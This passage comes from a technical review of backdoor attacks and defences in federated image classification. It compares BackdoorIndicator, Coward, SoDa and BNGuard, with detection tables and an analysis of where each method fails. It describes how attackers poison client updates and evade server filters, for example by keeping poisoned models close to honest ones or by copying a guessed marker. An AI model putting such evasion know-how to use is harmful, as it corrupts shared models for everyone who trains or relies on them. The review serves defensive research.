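1. The server gives each out-of-distribution image a random label from the main task, so one digit may be a "truck" and the next a "frog".
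2. It trains the global model on these images and sends the result to the clients, who train it further on their own data.
3. It tests each client's model on the same images, one label at a time.
4. If a model still gives the planted answer on more than 95% of the images with some label, the server rejects the client and takes that label to be the attacker's target.

The method relies on the observation that planting a second backdoor tends to preserve an earlier one with the same target label. As an invented example, suppose the server has trained the model to label 100 images of digits "truck". After an honest client trains on ordinary photographs, its model gives that label to only 40 of the digits. An attacker trains on photographs of Southwest planes that he has labelled "truck". This also strengthens the label on other unfamiliar images, so his model still gives it to 98 of the digits.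 The high count lets the server reject his model without having seen a Southwest plane or knowing that the attack involved planes.

This works only if learning one kind of unfamiliar image affects the model's answers on another. Li and Dai attribute this effect to the network representing unfamiliar inputs in a shared region of its features, away from the ordinary ones. Edge-case inputs partly fit this explanation, because the 2020 attack scored its candidates by their distance from the ordinary clusters. But two inputs can be far from the clusters and also far from each other. In the earlier invented network, with clusters at (0, 0) and (6, 0), the ornate seven was at (6, 6). A planted image at (6, −6) would have the same density, yet training on the seven might not change the model's answer on it. A Southwest plane also looks much more like an ordinary plane than a digit does, so only an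 experiment can show whether the marker responds to an edge-case backdoor.

Li and Dai reported that BackdoorIndicator consistently outperformed earlier defences in a wide range of settings. Li and colleagues tested it independently, but only on backdoors with an added pattern. They mentioned edge-case attacks but did not test them.

### False alarms

Their simulations had 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random each round. The attack began in round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds. The researchers varied how unevenly they divided the classes among clients. The table gives the percentage of attackers that the server caught, followed by the percentage of honest clients that it wrongly rejected. Coward is the researchers' own method.

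| Data | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | 99.0 / 33.4 | 97.5 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 62.0 / 37.5 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, mildly uneven | 97.0 / 22.6 | 95.0 / 47.0 | 98.0 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 5.0 / 32.8 | 76.0 / 43.6 | 98.0 / 8.6 |
| EMNIST, mildly uneven | 100.0 / 22.0 | 99.0 / 57.8 | 98.0 / 1.6 |
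| EMNIST, very uneven | 9.0 / 32.1 | 96.0 / 45.6 | 98.0 / 8.3 |

BackdoorIndicator caught 93% of attackers on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, while none of the five older filters caught more than 62%. This is fairly strong evidence for the idea of a marker, because the result comes from researchers promoting a rival method. But the server also rejected 31% of honest clients in that test, or almost three of the nine in a round with one attacker.

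Li and colleagues blame networks' tendency to assign out-of-distribution images to some class with high confidence. Suppose an honest client has mostly photographs of ships, and after training its model labels nearly every digit "ship". The model then gives the planted answer on nearly all the digits the server had labelled "ship", so the server rejects the client as an attacker targeting "ship". In their CIFAR-10 test, some honest clients' models came close to or passed the 95% threshold for some label even when the server had planted nothing.

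Planting made this worse. More labels passed the threshold, and the label a client's model favoured changed from round to round. The researchers think the random labels caused this, because the server trains the model to give different answers for digits that look almost the same.

They also link the false alarms to differences between clients' data, but their figures support this only on CIFAR-10, where the false alarm rate rose from 23% to 31% as the data became more uneven. On EMNIST, it fell from 58% to 46%. The choice of marker images made a larger difference. With CIFAR-10 as the main task, BackdoorIndicator rejected 14% of honest clients when the marker used photographs from CIFAR-100, 24% when it used handwriting and 57% when it used random noise. Images that resemble the task did not always produce fewer false alarms, since photographs produced more than handwriting when CIFAR-100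 was the main task.

### Coward, a marker that backdoors erase

Li and colleagues then studied backdoors with different target labels. They trained a network to give one label to slightly warped images, then trained it to give another label to images with a pixel pattern. As the network learned the second backdoor, the first one's success rate fell steadily, and clearly more than under ordinary further training, an effect they call a collision.

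Coward uses collisions to reverse the test. The server first gives every class of out-of-distribution images a fixed label, so that all handwritten zeros are "airplane" and all ones are "automobile". It then takes a fifth of the images, warps them slightly, and teaches the model to label all the warped ones "ship". Its training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} \ell\big(f(x), \pi(y)\big) \;+ \sum_{x \in D_w} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}), y_m\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \|w - w_t\|$$

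where $\ell$ measures the error of an answer, $D_p$ contains the out-of-distribution images and $D_w$ the fifth that the server warps. The fixed label for class $y$ is $\pi(y)$, $\tilde{x}$ is the warped version of $x$, and $y_m$ is the marker's label, here "ship". The last term keeps the model close to the previous global model.

Honest training only partly weakens this marker. An attacker who trains the model to label Southwest planes as trucks should erase most of it, because that training also shifts the model's answers on unfamiliar images towards "truck". The server therefore rejects every client whose model labels fewer than 5% of the warped images "ship". In a small test with ten clients who all took part in every round, the attacker behaved honestly for the first 20 rounds. When he began his attack, his model's score on the marker dropped almost to zero, while the other nine clients'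 scores stayed high.

That clear separation depends on batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale the features in a layer with running averages of their mean and variance collected during training. The server keeps a separate set of these averages for the marker images and swaps it in before each check. When the researchers omitted this swap, the marker disappeared from honest clients' models too.

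As the table shows, Coward caught at least 98% of the attackers and rejected fewer than 10% of honest clients. It also caught 97.5% of attackers using the projection method from the 2020 experiments, here with a faint pattern added to CIFAR-10 images, and rejected 4.2% of honest clients. BackdoorIndicator caught 92.0% of those attackers and rejected 34.1% of honest clients. Planting the marker reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 to 1.6 points compared with Multi-Krum, which plants no marker.

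A high detection rate did not always mean a weak backdoor. Chameleon is an attack that makes the model represent its targets much like ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, Coward caught the attacker 94.5% of the time, but the backdoor still had a success rate of 26.1%. BackdoorIndicator caught the attacker less often, 87.0% of the time, yet the success rate was only 8.4%. A few accepted updates can apparently be enough to plant a backdoor if they come at the right moment.

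### Where Coward could fail

According to Li and colleagues, a model's bias towards one label does less harm in Coward because a high score now indicates an honest client. But the bias helps a client only if it favours the marker's label. If an honest client's model labels every digit "truck", warped or not, it retains none of a "ship" marker, and the server rejects the client. The researchers show several honest clients with increasing bias, all of whom the server correctly accepted. The most biased client's model gave nearly all the digits one label, but this happened to be the marker's label.

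In less extreme cases, the protection probably comes from the low threshold and from the warping, which the model associates with "ship" strongly enough to override a moderate bias. When the researchers raised the threshold from 5% to 20%, the false alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 13.9%. They found that honest clients with very skewed data were the most likely to lose the marker. Coward therefore makes far fewer mistakes than BackdoorIndicator, but most of its mistakes still affect clients with unusual data.

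A more serious gap is that BackdoorIndicator may miss an attacker whose target label is the same as the marker's. By the method's reasoning, the attacker's backdoor should preserve the marker, so the server would take the attacker for an honest client. Li and colleagues tested nine marker labels on CIFAR-10, but the attacker's target was always the one remaining label. The server could choose a new marker label at random every round, but an attacker with a fixed target would still pass in about one round in ten. That may be often enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs, because the attackers in the 2020 experiments succeeded while taking part in only one round in ten.

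They did test an attacker who guesses the marker's label and plants a copy of the marker to hide the attack. When he changed his guess every round, the detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%. The backdoor's success rate in the global model rose only to 22.9%, from the roughly 10% expected with no backdoor, because the copied marker interfered with his own backdoor and weakened it.

The test closest to an edge-case attack used a semantic backdoor, like the green cars of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. With four different marker patterns, the server caught at least 98% of these attackers, and the backdoor never worked. The server also wrongly rejected between 7% and 17% of honest clients, somewhat more than in the same tests on backdoors triggered by added patterns. The result is encouraging because the attack did not alter the target inputs, but it may not carry over to targets such as Southwest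 planes, which are probably further from the honest clients' data than an unusual car is from other cars.

Both methods also require the server to examine every client's model separately, so they do not work with secure aggregation in its ordinary form.

### Backdoors on inputs outside the task

In BackdoorIndicator and Coward, the server uses out-of-distribution images, but an attacker can use them too. This is the case $p = 0$, which Wang and colleagues had excluded as easier to detect. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) examined it in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*. Their example is a traffic-sign classifier that gives the attacker's chosen answer for a picture of a tree or a house number, which would not look suspicious by the road.

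Such a backdoor does a different kind of harm from one on edge cases. A house number has no correct label in a traffic-sign task, so a clean model also gets it wrong, but nobody has chosen its wrong answer. With the backdoor, the attacker knows in advance that the model will output "stop", for example. The name $p = 0$ is slightly misleading here, because house numbers are not rare if a car's camera regularly sends them to the classifier. They differ from other inputs in having no correct label in the task.

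The attacker in these tests controlled fewer than half of the clients, including their data and training, but didn't know the honest clients' models or the server's defence. In the main experiments, the main task was to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and 30% of each malicious client's data consisted of handwritten digits with a single target label. This attacker was much stronger than the one in the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, who sent about 1% of the updates.

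In the plain version of the attack, the malicious clients trained on this mixture. As expected from the 2020 exclusion, their updates stood out, and both Multi-Krum and FLAME rejected about 95% of them. The researchers then built a stealthier version, SoDa, in which each malicious client also trains an honest model on its own clean data and keeps its poisoned model close to the honest one in both distance and direction.

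SoDa was tested against eight defences: Multi-Krum, FLAME, Multi-Metrics, DeepSight, SignGuard, FoolsGold, the robust learning rate and RFA. On CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the test digits under seven of them. RFA, which uses the geometric median, held the rate to 66.9%, but the rate rose to 100% when the attacker controlled 45% of the clients. Multi-Krum accepted 60.5% of the poisoned updates and only 47.4% of the honest ones.

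The next table gives the percentage of poisoned updates that each filter accepted on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues designed BNGuard to defend against SoDa. In the tests with 100 clients, the server picked 20 per round.

| Test | Multi-Krum | FLAME | BNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, 20 clients | 5.5 | 4.5 | – |
| SoDa, 20 clients | 60.5 | 63.3 | about 1 |
| SoDa, 100 clients with similar data | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
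| SoDa, 100 clients with uneven data | 44.5 | 64.8 | 3.5 |

In the two tests with 100 clients, the attack needed uneven data across clients, as well as stealth, to succeed. When all the clients had similar data, the older filters caught nearly every poisoned update, and the attack's success rate stayed near 10%. When the data were uneven, honest updates differed so much that the poisoned ones did not stand out, and the success rate was almost 100%.

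On CIFAR-100, the projection method from 2020 got past the filters about as often as SoDa did. When the attackers used it with the same digits, Multi-Krum accepted 80% of their updates and FLAME accepted 90%. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted only 5% and FLAME 8%.

The researchers also tried other pairs of tasks and targets, the most realistic of which combined German traffic signs with photographs of house numbers. On that pair, SoDa succeeded 94% of the time against Multi-Krum and 96% against FLAME. With pictures of clothing as the targets, the rates were only 12% and 25%, so the choice of images can matter a lot.

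### What BNGuard responds to

BNGuard uses the running averages in batch-normalisation layers. The server takes the averages from the first such layer of each client's model, where there is one mean $\mu_c$ and one variance $\sigma_c$ for every channel $c$ of the features. It condenses them into four numbers,

$$\big(\operatorname{mean}_c \mu_c,\;\; \operatorname{var}_c \mu_c,\;\; \operatorname{mean}_c \sigma_c,\;\; \operatorname{var}_c \sigma_c\big),$$

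sorts the clients into two groups by these numbers, and averages only the updates of the larger group.

A simplified example with image brightness shows why this can work. Suppose photographs have an average brightness of 0.45, and honest clients' averages range from 0.43 to 0.47. Digits on a black background average 0.13. A client whose data are 30% digits then averages 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.354, far below the honest clients. Even if this client keeps his weights close to an honest model's, his running averages still reflect the images he trained on.

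In tests with unevenly divided data, BNGuard kept SoDa's success rate below 9% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.2% on CIFAR-100, close to what a perfect filter would achieve. Across three set-ups, it accepted an average of 99.2% of honest updates and 1.5% of poisoned ones. When it used the averages from all the layers instead of the first, it accepted 53% of the poisoned updates. The useful signal is therefore in the simple visual properties that the first layers respond to.

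For this reason, BNGuard would probably be much less effective against edge-case attacks, though Xu and colleagues did not test it on them. If photographs of Southwest planes have an average brightness of 0.50, an attacker whose data are 30% planes has an average of 0.465, which is within the range for honest participants. The 2020 attacks worked on edge cases, but Xu and colleagues regard them as less effective targets because a model that generalises well may classify them correctly. Their reasoning describes the model before the attack.

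Like Multi-Metrics, BNGuard rejects honest clients even in rounds without attackers, because it always forms two groups. The tests included no attack designed to make the running averages look normal, although the attacker controls everything his clients submit. The method also needs a network with batch normalisation, which language models generally do not use.

Xu and colleagues cite BackdoorIndicator but did not include it in their comparison. It would have been an interesting test, because their attacker trains the model to give handwritten digits a single label, and a server using BackdoorIndicator or Coward may plant its marker on digits too. The attacker's training would then probably affect the marker strongly, which should make the attacker easy to catch.

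### Recognising a strange input when the model is in use

The results on SoDa show that poisoned updates are not always easy for a server to detect during training when $p = 0$, at least when clients' data differ and the attacker takes care to hide. Once the model is in use, a defender can instead screen each input and refuse to answer if it looks nothing like the training data. The 2020 exclusion was about recognising inputs in this way. Xu and colleagues did not test such screening, so their results do not show that the inputs have become harder to recognise.

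Such screening may also be unreliable because it often uses the model's own features, as the density test in the 2020 attack did. A backdoored model that confidently labels digits as trucks may have learned to place them near its cluster of trucks, where they would no longer stand out. A defender could avoid this by computing the features with a separate model that the attacker had no part in training.

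Screening also does less harm when $p = 0$ than for edge cases. A photo classifier can refuse to label a handwritten digit without harm, because none of its labels would be correct. If it refuses a photograph of a Southwest plane, the user loses an answer that a model without the backdoor would probably have got right. Suppose one photograph in a million is a target of an edge-case backdoor, and the defender refuses the most unusual one in every thousand. Even if this stops every target, it also rejects 999 other photographs for each one, and many of them will be rare but valid inputs.
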